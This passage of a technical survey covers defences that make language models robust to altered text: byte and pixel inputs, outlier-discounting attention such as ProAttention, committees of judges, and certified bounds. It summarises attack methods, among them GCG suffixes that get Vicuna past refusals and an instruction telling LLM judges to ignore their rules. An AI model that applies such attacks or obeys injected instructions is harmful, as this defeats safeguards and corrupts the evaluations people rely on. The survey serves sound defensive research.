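A cut is either there or not, which leaves training with no gradient to follow. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output with the output of the chunks before it,

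z̄ₜ = Pₜ ẑₜ + (1 − Pₜ) z̄ₜ₋₁,

where ẑₜ is the main network's output for chunk t and Pₜ is the score of the boundary that opened it. An uncertain boundary thus has less effect than a clear one, and training can adjust the scores gradually. An extra term in the training objective keeps the average chunk near a chosen length. The main network can itself be an H-Net, which gives two levels of chunks.

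Hwang and colleagues trained each model on the same clean text with the same amount of computing, then tested it on the altered versions of HellaSwag. Separating the two capital-letter changes from the other three makes the results for the larger models easier to interpret.

| Model | Clean text | Capitals changed | Characters or spaces changed | All five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based transformer | 58.0% | 35.5% | 30.3% | 32.3% |
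| H-Net, cuts only at spaces and similar bytes | 61.5% | 51.3% | 32.1% | 39.8% |
| H-Net, one level of learned cuts | 59.5% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 38.6% |
| H-Net, two levels of learned cuts | 62.2% | 52.9% | 32.9% | 40.9% |

Most of H-Net's advantage comes from handling capitals, which a developer could also remove by converting all text to lower case. For missing letters, repeated letters and added spaces, the best H-Net is less than three points ahead of the token-based model, and neither is far above guessing. One level of learned cuts did slightly worse than always cutting at spaces, so learned boundaries account for little of the gain.

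Reading bytes did not by itself improve accuracy on altered text either. In a smaller set of models, two that ran all their layers on every byte averaged 30.7% and 30.9% on the altered texts, while the token-based transformer averaged 30.9%. The byte models lost less accuracy only because they started with lower scores on clean text, 40.5% and 42.0% against the transformer's 54.5%. At equal compute, reading bytes helped only when the model grouped them.

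In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (May 2026), Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues presented an H-Net whose target chunk length changes during training. The target stays at 5 bytes for the first 60% of training, then rises towards 6.5, which is meant to help the model learn fine detail before it learns to compress. They compared it with a token-based model of the Llama 3.2 design, trained on the same collection of web text.

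| Model | HellaSwag, clean | HellaSwag, average of five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 design, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.0% | 27.7% |
| H-Net with a fixed target, 1.3 billion | 55.0% | 30.8% |
| H-Net with the adaptive target, 1.3 billion | 54.9% | 31.6% |

The adaptive model beats the Llama design by 3.9 points on altered text, but most of that gain comes from all-capital text, where it scores 39.7% against 29.6%. Adapting the target improved on the ordinary H-Net by only 0.8 points. The Llama model may also be a weak baseline, since Hwang and colleagues' somewhat smaller token-based transformer, trained on the same web collection, scored 58.0% on clean HellaSwag, nine points higher than the Llama model.

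Byte-based models remain uncommon. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, attribute this mainly to inefficiency. BLT still generates text slowly because it produces one byte at a time. In one of their remedies, the light decoder drafts several bytes ahead and the full model checks the draft. They estimate that this cuts memory traffic during generation by up to 77% without changing the output. Slow generation matters less for a classifier, which processes a long text but returns only a label.

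### Text as pictures

A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" have different byte codes but look the same on the page, so a model that processes an image of the text should hardly be affected by the swap. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that works this way. A program draws each token as a grey image of 50 by 20 pixels, with the letters scaled to fit. A single layer converts the pixels into an embedding, which an ordinary transformer then processes. The model still outputs tokens, so it can write text without drawing it.

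Yang and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in having the usual table of embeddings. They replaced growing shares of the characters with others from a fixed list. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, accuracy fell by 0.3 for the pixel model and by 0.6 for the text model. The 0.6 loss is hard to interpret because it would put the text model below the roughly 50% accuracy of guessing.

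The difference in perplexity was far larger. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The figures below are for LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels.

| Share of characters replaced | Text model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 269 | 139 |
| 10% | 18,581 | 185 |
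| 30% | 63,840 | 311 |
| 50% | 79,457 | 485 |

The text model's perplexity rose almost 300-fold and the pixel model's about 3.5-fold. On SST-2, the text model's perplexity rose 43-fold to 98,692, and the pixel model's rose 1.4-fold to 1,073. A model that gave each of the vocabulary's 32,001 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,001, so the text model did worse than that on SST-2.

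The pixel model's perplexity is also high, even on clean text. It is a small model, trained for five hours on one graphics processor, and a perplexity of 139 means that it predicts English poorly. Its predictions were stable in these tests, but the results provide little evidence about how a capable pixel model would perform.

The test also made the task easier for the pixel model. A tokenizer still decides which letters go into each image, and altered letters would normally change how it divides the text. Yang and colleagues kept the divisions from the clean text, which a deployed system would not have, and they describe the problem as open. The experiment therefore leaves out the fragmentation that makes typos harmful.

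*MIXAR* (2026) describes a larger pixel-based model, with 477 million parameters. When an attack replaced letters with look-alikes at a rate of 10%, versions of this model kept 54–83% of their clean accuracy on two language tasks, while token-based models kept 26–56%.

### What comes from architecture and what from training

BLT and H-Net differ from token-based models in several ways at once. Tao and colleagues tried to separate the effects by comparing 27 models under the same random noise. Nine were sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into one list of numbers and should give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The other 18 were language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

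For the embedding models, they measured how well the similarity of two lists matched human ratings of the sentences' similarity. Let ε be the share of characters or words that the noise affects. The share of the clean score that remained was close to

e^(−kε),

so a larger k means a faster decline. When the noise deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models. When it replaced characters, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. At a noise rate of 10%, the models kept 87–89% of their score in the first case and 51–63% in the second.

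Averaged across all noise levels, the standard deviation between models was 2.2% of their mean under word noise and 14.2% under character noise. For the 18 language models, which Tao and colleagues compared by how much noise changed the predicted next token, the figures were 2.0% and 4.8%.

The tokenizer explains much of the difference between models. Among embedding models that shared a tokenizer, the spread under character noise fell from 14.2% to between 5.6% and 8.6%. Tao and colleagues also grouped the same number of wrong characters into longer runs, which damaged fewer words. Compared with single wrong characters, runs of 12 halved the disturbance to the token sequence and reduced the spread from 14.3% to 5.6%.

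To test the effect of training, they took eight text encoders with different designs, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Under word noise, the encoders' values of k ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. They then gave all eight the same short contrastive training, which moves the representations of matching sentences closer together and pushes those of other sentences apart. Afterwards every k was between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as for the nine finished models. The spread between the encoders fell from 14.3% to 2.8% under word noise, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise.

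Tao and colleagues gave the same training to CANINE, an encoder that processes single characters, and to three encoders with ordinary tokenizers. At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 49–55%. Under word noise, all four kept 85–90%.

Tao and colleagues conclude that models respond alike because of their training objective, not their architecture. This is true for missing words, where eight arrangements of layers gave nearly the same result after the same training. But if architecture includes the input encoding, the conclusion is wrong for misspelled words, because CANINE kept its advantage when the models were trained identically.

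Training on noisy text also helps models handle wrong letters, though by less in these experiments. A BERT model trained partly on sentences with random character errors kept 59% of its score at 10% noise, compared with 52% for one trained on clean sentences. That 7-point gain is less than half of CANINE's lead of about 17 points over the average of the other encoders.

The benefit of noisy training varied between language models. It raised the sentiment accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 55% to 74% on text with 30% of characters wrong, and left accuracy on clean text at 91%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised accuracy from 57% to 62% at that noise level but lowered it by two to five percentage points at every lower level, including on clean text.

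How much an edit changes the tokens is also an imperfect guide to robustness. Of the five tokenizers, the one in the embedding model GTR-T5 was the most sensitive to character errors, yet GTR-T5 declined more slowly than the other eight finished models. When a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit changed the sentence's representation about three times as much, probably because it also removed meaning.

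### Random typos and chosen ones

The noise in almost all these experiments was random, and TokSuite's native speakers wrote their changes without aiming at a particular model's weaknesses. Attackers look for the edit that does the most damage. Replacing one letter in a 400-letter review can produce 10,000 different versions. If ten of them change a classifier's answer, a random replacement succeeds about once in a thousand tries, but an attacker who can test all 10,000 always succeeds. Such an edit can be ruled out only by an exhaustive search or by a proof, and proofs are possible for some character-level networks.

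Black-box attacks approximate that search, and in principle they work just as well on a model without a tokenizer. DeepWordBug, which *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) used in its tests, misspells the tokens that matter most to the prediction.

Models that process characters are still vulnerable to attacks of this kind. The 2021 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* lists character-level networks among the targets of published attacks. It also describes a white-box attack that makes a few character edits selected to raise the model's error as much as possible.

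No one appears to have published a test of BLT or H-Net against an optimised attack. Their boundaries could be a new weakness, because an edit can move them. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) shows how much the position of boundaries can matter, even on clean text. The researchers let a one-billion-parameter BLT start patches at only 10% of the bytes in worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The model got 19.0% of the computed results right when the entropy rule placed the boundaries, and 51.8% with the same number of patches but a boundary after every equals sign. It is unknown whether an attacker could cause a similar loss with a few typos.

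*When Vision Fails* (2023) describes a more deliberate attack on pixel-based models, using combining marks, the Unicode characters that add accents and dots to letters. An attacker who can only submit text cannot set each pixel freely, as an attacker altering a photograph can. But the marks allow small, targeted changes to the image of the text, and these fooled both image transformers and programs that recognise printed characters. Pixel models resist swaps of look-alike letters well, but those swaps target character codes, and an attacker facing a pixel model would change the image instead.

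## Attention layers that discount outlying tokens

Typo codes and byte encodings act before a text reaches a model's main layers, and they do not protect against synonym swaps. Inside the model, attention averages over the whole text, so one extreme value can shift the result a long way. Statisticians face the same problem with faulty measurements, and one remedy is to give extreme values less weight. Several research groups have built attention layers that do this.

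### Estimating from nearby tokens

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It compares one token's query q with the key kⱼ of every token j, and a better match gives the value vⱼ more weight in the average. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, start from another way of writing this average:

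z = Σⱼ vⱼ K(q − kⱼ) / Σⱼ K(q − kⱼ).

Here K is a bell-shaped curve that falls as the distance between the query q and the key kⱼ grows. Ordinary attention scores each key by the dot product q·kⱼ. The squared distance is ‖q‖² + ‖kⱼ‖² − 2q·kⱼ, so if all keys have the same length, only the dot product differs between tokens and the two rules agree.

Statisticians use this formula to estimate a quantity at one point from measurements at nearby points. Its denominator estimates how dense the keys are around the query, a technique called kernel density estimation. A stray key distorts the estimate, and Han and colleagues tried three ways to correct the distortion.

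One version compares each key with the overall density and reduces the weight of keys that fit it poorly. The weights and the density depend on each other, so computing them exactly takes many iterations, but a single iteration proved accurate enough. Another version shifts weight from sparse regions to dense ones, which requires solving an optimisation problem in every layer.

The last version draws several random subsets of the tokens, each 80% as long as the text. It computes the density at the query for each subset and uses only the subset with the median density. A few odd tokens can make the density extreme in some subsets, but they rarely change the median. The disadvantage is that the layer leaves out part of every text, including clean ones.

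### Giving some coordinates less weight

*Elliptical Attention* changes how the layer measures closeness. Ordinary distance treats all coordinates of a query and a key alike. Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024) give each coordinate c its own weight:

d(q, k)² = Σ_c m_c (q_c − k_c)².

They set m_c to the average amount by which coordinate c of the value vectors changes from one layer to the next, scaled so that the largest weight is 1. A coordinate that hardly changes probably contributes little, so differences along it should count for less. If m_c is 0.1, a disturbance of 3 units along coordinate c adds 0.9 to the squared distance instead of 9. The weights are computed from the value vectors, so they add no parameters to train.

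Nielsen and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far noise in a query can move the output, and this limit falls as the coordinate weights fall. However, reducing this limit does not guarantee a smaller change in practice, and noise along a coordinate with a weight of 1 still has its full effect.

Both groups trained small language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the new attention from the start. They then replaced some words in the test articles with the string "AAA". Nielsen and colleagues replaced 2.5% of words. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

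| Attention | Clean text | After word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.29 | 74.56 |
| Kernel density, odd keys down-weighted | 32.29 | 55.68 |
| Kernel density, weight shifted to dense regions | 32.18 | 54.97 |
| Kernel density, median subset | 34.68 | 52.14 |
| Elliptical Attention | 32.00 | 52.59 |

After the swaps, the ordinary model's perplexity more than doubled, while the median-subset model's rose by half. Elliptical Attention did almost as well and had the best score on clean text. Nielsen and colleagues' figures for the older designs match Han and colleagues' to the last decimal, so Nielsen's group probably copied them instead of retraining the models. The 0.45 difference between the two best models is therefore too small to rank them.

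The substitute "AAA" is also easy to discount because it means nothing and fits no context. An attacker instead picks a plausible word that pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. These results show that the new layers handle noise better, but they provide little evidence about whether the layers resist a deliberate attack.

### Attention as a least-squares problem

In *ProTransformer*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested their modified attention layer, ProAttention, against such attacks. The layer also works in an already trained model without further training. It keeps the ordinary attention weights aⱼ but changes how the values are combined.

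The ordinary output is the point z that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the values:

Σⱼ aⱼ ‖vⱼ − z‖².

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so Σⱼ 2aⱼ(z − vⱼ) = 0. Since the weights add up to 1, this gives z = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, which is the attention formula.

Squaring makes distant values very influential. A value 6 units away adds 36 to the sum for each unit of attention, while one 2 units away adds 4, so the minimum moves towards the distant value. Hou and colleagues replace the square with a penalty ρ that stops growing:

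ρ(r) = r − r²/2γ if r < γ, and γ/2 if r ≥ γ.

When a value is more than γ away from z, a small change in z does not change the value's penalty, so the value no longer affects the output.

There is no direct formula for the new minimum. The layer therefore starts from the ordinary average and improves it in steps. At each step it replaces the penalty for each token with a simple quadratic curve that touches ρ at the current distance and is nowhere below it. The minimum of these curves is another weighted average:

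z_new = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, with wⱼ = max(1/‖vⱼ − z‖ − 1/γ, 0).

The curves are never below the true penalty, so a step that lowers them cannot raise the penalty. Hou and colleagues use this to prove that the total penalty never increases, although the steps may end at a local minimum.

Each update computes all the distances and then a new average, which takes about as much work as an ordinary attention pass. The default is three updates, or about three extra passes. In BERT, three updates raised the average running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds, and five raised it to 19.9.

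### Two worked examples

Suppose each value is a single number and γ is 4. Three ordinary tokens have the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and an attacked token has the value 9. In the first case, all four tokens receive equal attention. In the second, the attacked token receives 0.9 of the attention and the other three split the remaining 0.1 equally.

| Value | Equal attention: distance from average | Equal attention: wⱼ | Attacked token holds 0.9: distance from average | Attacked token holds 0.9: wⱼ |
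|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 9 (attacked) | 6.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

With equal attention, the plain average is 3.0, far from all three ordinary values. The attacked token is more than 4 units away, so its weight falls to zero, and the first update gives about 1.03. A second gives about 1.01.

When the attacked token holds 0.9 of the attention, the standard attention average is 8.2. The three unattacked tokens are then more than 4 units from that average, so the update removes them and moves the output to 9, making the attack's effect worse.

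In this example, the outcome changes when the attacked token holds about half of the attention. The method therefore assumes that attacked tokens do not dominate attention, and an attacker has reason to break that assumption. In the scam-message experiments described earlier, the most damaging edits targeted the tokens with the highest attention weights.

One possible remedy is to make attention more even. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reviews several such changes, including a higher "temperature" T. This in effect raises each attention weight to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 3, the attacked token's share in the second example would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. But it would also reduce the attention given to the most informative word in a clean text.

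Maloyan's review also covers limiting individual attention weights and using layers whose sensitivity has a mathematical bound, an idea related to networks with proven guarantees. Maloyan concludes that such changes help against some attacks in experiments, but that no one has rigorously proved they make language models more stable.

### Results on news articles

Hou and colleagues tested ProAttention on AG News, a set of news articles that a classifier sorts into four topics. They used BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and two smaller versions, ALBERT and DistilBERT. They attacked the models with TextFooler and PWWS, which substitute synonyms; DeepWordBug, which misspells words; and TextBugger, which does both. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after ProAttention replaced the standard attention layers.

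| Model | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 20.6% → 48.9% | 26.1% → 41.8% | 38.9% → 59.5% | 35.9% → 63.1% |
| BERT | 19.7% → 39.2% | 31.7% → 48.3% | 37.5% → 51.8% | 43.1% → 56.2% |
| DistilBERT | 13.2% → 29.3% | 33.6% → 48.7% | 30.0% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 50.5% |
| RoBERTa | 13.0% → 24.4% | 32.5% → 34.3% | 41.2% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 39.4% |

Accuracy under attack rose in all sixteen cases. Under TextFooler, the gain was 28.3 points for ALBERT and 19.5 for BERT, but RoBERTa gained only 1.8 under TextBugger. Accuracy on clean text changed by at most one point. BERT's 19.5-point gain appears to come from a run with five updates, since three updates gave 18.1.

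The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the penalty. Hou and colleagues also tried two penalties that grow in proportion to distance, which reduce an outlying token's influence without eliminating it. Under TextFooler, these raised BERT's accuracy by only about four points.

The layer probably discounts most attacked tokens without removing them. On film reviews, the squared distance between an attacked token's value and the clean output was between 6.2 and 8.1 in BERT's twelve attention modules. The distance itself was therefore about 2.5 to 2.8, below the default γ of 4.

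### Small edits and close synonyms

If the layer works by discounting outliers, it should help less against edits that do not stand out. Hou and colleagues found support for this when they varied the limits on TextFooler in their tests of ALBERT. In these tests, similarity is a score between the embeddings of a word and its replacement, with a maximum of 1.

| Limit on the attacker | Ordinary ALBERT | ALBERT with ProAttention |
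|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of words changed | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| At most 20% of words changed | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| At most 40% of words changed | 25.7% | 48.9% |
| Similarity of at least 0.9 | 79.0% | 82.7% |
| Similarity of at least 0.7 | 40.1% | 61.6% |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 (default) | 20.6% | 48.9% |

The layer adds more than 20 points when the attacker can change many words or use loose synonyms, but only three or four when the attacker can change just a tenth of the words or must choose very close synonyms. Most attacks fail under those strict limits anyway, but the ones that succeed are the hardest for a person to notice.

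Discounting unusual tokens can also remove information that the task needs. This happened on RTE, which tests whether one passage follows from another, and where a single word can decide the answer. The table shows results for DistilBERT with different values of γ under one setting of TextFooler.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DistilBERT | 62.5% | 7.9% |
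| γ = 0.2 | 63.3% | 9.4% |
| γ = 0.3 | 62.4% | 20.6% |
| γ = 0.4 | 56.0% | 28.2% |
| γ = 0.6 | 53.1% | 16.3% |

In their summary of this task, Hou and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 63.3% and an accuracy under attack of 28.2%, but no single version achieved both. Setting γ to 0.3 raises accuracy under attack by almost 13 points with practically no loss of clean accuracy, but at 0.6 clean accuracy is close to chance.

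### Combining the layer with adversarial training

Hou and colleagues also compared ProAttention with adversarial training, for which they added 1,000 attacked articles to BERT's training data in every round. They trained a separate model for each attack, using examples from that attack. This favours adversarial training, because a real defender does not know which attack to expect.

| BERT on AG News | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
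|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.7% | 31.7% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| ProAttention | 39.2% | 48.3% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| Adversarial training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 42.4% | 62.6% |
| Both | 56.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Adversarial training helped more than the new layer against the three attacks that swap words, though by only three points against TextFooler. Against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, training added five points while the new layer added fourteen. Training may have helped less here because a word has far more misspellings than synonyms, so a few thousand examples cover a smaller share of them.

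Combining ProAttention with adversarial training worked best against every attack. Against TextFooler, the two defences gained 19.5 and 22.4 points separately and 37.1 points together, so most of the layer's benefit adds to what BERT learns from attacked examples. On long film reviews, where TextFooler is more effective, BERT's accuracy was 11.8% with no defence, 22.1% with ProAttention, 33.6% with adversarial training and 42.0% with both.

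### Attacking the modified model

Judging by its query counts, TextFooler appears to have searched for edits that fooled the modified models, using those models' own scores. It sent an average of 335 queries per article to ordinary BERT and 377 to the modified version, and for ALBERT the average rose from 316 to 418. The gains in robustness would mean little if Hou and colleagues had instead created the altered texts with ordinary BERT and then tested the modified version on them.

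The text attacks still used their standard strategy. An attacker who knew about the new layer could look for harmful substitutes with values close to those of the surrounding tokens, or for edits that draw more than half of the attention. The attacks did not look for either, so the accuracies in the tables may be higher than they would be against such an attacker.

Hou and colleagues tested the difference between static and adaptive attacks more directly on Vicuna, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The attack, GCG, appends a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request to make the chatbot answer instead of refusing. It uses the model's gradients to choose the string. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I'm sorry".

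The defence for Vicuna uses a gentler penalty, the Huber penalty. It treats values vⱼ within a distance δ of z as ordinary attention does and reduces the weight of more distant ones to δ/‖vⱼ − z‖. A smaller δ makes the defence stronger.

| Attack on Vicuna | Ordinary attention | ProAttention, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings found on ordinary Vicuna | 91.8% | 21.8% |
| Strings found on the model under attack | 87.4% | 78.6% |

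The new layer cut the attack success rate by 70 percentage points against strings prepared on the ordinary model, but by only about 9 points at the largest attack budget when the attack could use the modified model's gradients. Most of the protection against the prepared strings therefore came from the attacker having prepared them for a different model. Only 1.8% of these strings worked with δ at 0.1, but Hou and colleagues do not list a direct attack at that setting.

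The layer may be no better at defending against prompt injection, since an injected instruction can be fluent text of a kind the model usually needs to attend to. Some defences instead use trained gates to limit how much attention injected instructions receive.

### Larger models and gentler penalties

The penalty that worked best for BERT did not suit larger models. Hou and colleagues attacked T5, with 770 million parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 billion, by altering words in the instruction that asks the model to classify a film review. With twelve words altered, the original penalty raised T5's accuracy from 29.7% to 61.4%, and it lowered clean accuracy by only two points. As with ALBERT, the layer did not improve accuracy in small attacks, where only three or four words were altered.

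On LLaMA, the same penalty reduced clean accuracy too much because the term 1/‖vⱼ − z‖ becomes very large for the value closest to the current average. The output then moves towards that value even when the text contains no outlier. The Huber penalty avoids this by leaving the weights of nearby values unchanged. A combination of the two, which also removes very distant values, kept LLaMA's clean accuracy. Hou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 17.8 points for LLaMA under attack.

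Users can add the layer to an existing model without retraining. They have to choose the penalty, its thresholds and the number of updates by testing, because the right settings depend on the model and the task.

### Size without a change of structure

Among the four classifiers that Hou and colleagues used on AG News, larger models were not consistently harder to fool, although larger models are usually more accurate on clean text. Without any defence, ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, kept 20.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, while RoBERTa, with 125 million, kept 13.0%. The models also differ in design and training, so the comparison is rough.

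Maloyan provides a closer comparison with two models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The experiments used language models as judges that score other models' answers. An attack succeeded if it changed the score by at least two points or reversed the judge's preference between two answers. One attack told the judge to ignore its instructions and give a score. The other used an evolutionary search of up to 1,000 queries to find a more effective text.

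| Judge | Success of the fixed instruction | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points. The larger Gemma model may resist the fixed instruction slightly better, but the search fooled both Gemma models about equally often. The smallest judge, Llama 3.2, resisted the search better than either. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best, but their developers also trained them differently, so the results do not show whether size was the reason.

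Results were similar for edits that were not aimed at a particular model. In the tokenizer experiments described earlier, a much larger model lost only slightly less accuracy.

### Committees of models

Designers can also leave each model's attention unchanged and combine the answers of several models. Maloyan proves a limited guarantee for m models whose output probabilities are averaged. If D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, then for a text x and its altered version x′,

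D(p(x), p(x′)) ≤ (1/m) Σⱼ D(pⱼ(x), pⱼ(x′)),

where pⱼ is the output of model j and p is the average. In other words, the group changes its output no more than its members do on average. It can still be less stable than its best member.

The experiments used majority votes instead, which this inequality does not cover. The search attack succeeded against the smaller Gemma judge 73.8% of the time. Against committees of three, five and seven different models, it succeeded 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3% of the time. A committee of seven needs about seven times as much computing, but the response time rises by only about 8% if the models run in parallel.

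Voting reduces errors only when most members are usually right, so it does not explain the improvement by itself. If seven independent judges each had a 73.8% chance of being fooled, the majority would be fooled about 92% of the time. The 54-point improvement is also measured against Gemma, the weakest baseline. Claude 3 Opus, the best single judge, had an attack success rate of 42.9%, and the committee of seven improves on that by about 24 points.

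Maloyan argues that committees help because a text optimised against one model fools the others only part of the time. Between open models, 50.5–62.6% of such attacks carried over. In preliminary tests, committees from a single model family showed a much smaller benefit, which fits this explanation. But an attacker who can query the whole committee can search directly for a text that fools four of the seven judges.

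## Networks with a proven limit on what an edit can change

When an attack on a classifier fails, a better search might still find an edit that works. For some networks, a program can prove that no such edit exists. It calculates a limit on how far any permitted edit could move the network's output, and certifies the text if the network's answer is correct and no movement within that limit would change it. The certificate holds against every attacker who keeps to the permitted edits, including one who knows the network's weights.

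RobEn can offer this kind of guarantee because it merges words until there are few enough code sequences for a program to try them all. Merging is much harder with synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows each word up to eight substitutes. If every word had to share a code with all its substitutes, 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000, including "good", "bad" and "terrible", would end up in one group. Without merging, a typical film review has about 10³¹ permitted versions, which is too many to try.

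### Passing intervals through a network

Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation (IBP), as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. IBP replaces each number in the network with an interval containing every value it could take under the permitted edits.

Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers and subtracts a threshold of 0.3. It answers "positive" if the result is above zero. In a two-word text, replacing words with synonyms keeps the first word's number between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second's between −0.1 and 0.2.

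| Step | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second word | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Score after subtracting 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The score is above zero for every combination of synonyms, so the program can certify the text without trying them one by one.

In a real network, each word has an embedding of several hundred numbers. For each position in the embedding, the program finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all their embeddings, along with many points that are not the embedding of any word.

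Most layers compute weighted sums. If input j has an interval with midpoint mⱼ and half-width rⱼ, the sum with weights aⱼ and constant b has

midpoint Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ + b and half-width Σⱼ |aⱼ|rⱼ.

Between these sums, networks apply simple functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Because these functions never decrease, the program only has to apply them to the two ends of the interval. To multiply two intervals, it multiplies their ends in all four combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds with these rules, whereas a search attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

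A separate box for each word lets every word change at once, which is too pessimistic if the attacker may make only a few edits. Huang and colleagues therefore began with the original sentence and every version of it that contains exactly one edit. These are the corners of a shape in the space of embeddings. To cover up to three edits, they stretched the shape to three times its size, keeping the original sentence in place. The stretched shape always contains the result of three edits, because their combined effect equals the average of the three single edits, each taken three times as far.

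### Why the intervals become too wide

The intervals IBP computes contain every possible value, but they often include impossible ones too. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 1.1 and a network computes x − x. The answer is always 0, but IBP treats the two copies of x as if they could vary separately. It computes a lower bound of 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.7 and an upper bound of 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.

Networks contain many calculations like this. Two units in one layer may both depend on the same word, and a later layer may subtract one from the other. The excess width then passes to the next layer, which can add to it. If each of twelve layers doubled the width, the final interval would be 4,096 times as wide as the first.

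Attention adds to the problem because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the text. If a query value lies between 1 and 2 and a key value lies between −1 and 3, their product lies between −2 and 6, so intervals of width 1 and 4 produce one of width 8.

An ordinary network therefore gets almost no certificates, even for texts on which it is stable. Both groups dealt with this by training the network to keep its intervals narrow. For each training text, the program works out the worst score that the intervals allow for the correct answer. Training then reduces a weighted mixture of the ordinary error and this worst-case error:

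(1 − κ) × ordinary error + κ × worst-case error.

A larger κ puts more emphasis on robustness. Jia and colleagues also started with very small boxes and expanded them to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced certified accuracy by 5 points.

The embeddings matter too, because a box fits some arrangements of synonyms much better than others. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that rearranges the embeddings before the program draws the boxes. Without it, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the reviews they used for development. Huang and colleagues raised the share of certified sentences by up to 33 percentage points by using embeddings that place synonyms close together.

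### Certified accuracy on reviews and news

Jia and colleagues tested three kinds of network on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters to each run of neighbouring words. An LSTM processes words in order and carries a memory from one to the next. A bag-of-words model averages the word embeddings and ignores word order. They attacked the networks with a genetic search for harmful synonyms.

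| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN | Random synonym swaps added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Bag of words | IBP | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM | IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the CNN with IBP training, the true worst-case accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so the bounds are nearly exact. IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and each round of training took two to four times as long. The LSTM did worst, probably because its intervals widen as they pass through one step per word.

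IBP training also changed which reviews remained vulnerable. When the attack fooled the ordinary CNN, the network had classified the original review with more than 70% confidence in 92% of cases. For the IBP-trained CNN, this figure was 14%, so most of its remaining failures were on reviews that were already hard for it to classify.

Huang and colleagues used shorter texts and limited the number of edits, so they could often check the proofs by trying every permitted version. They tested sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and news articles from AG News. A typo could only replace a character with one assigned neighbour on the keyboard. HotFlip, the attack in the table, uses gradients to choose replacements.

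| Texts and permitted edits | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy over every permitted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
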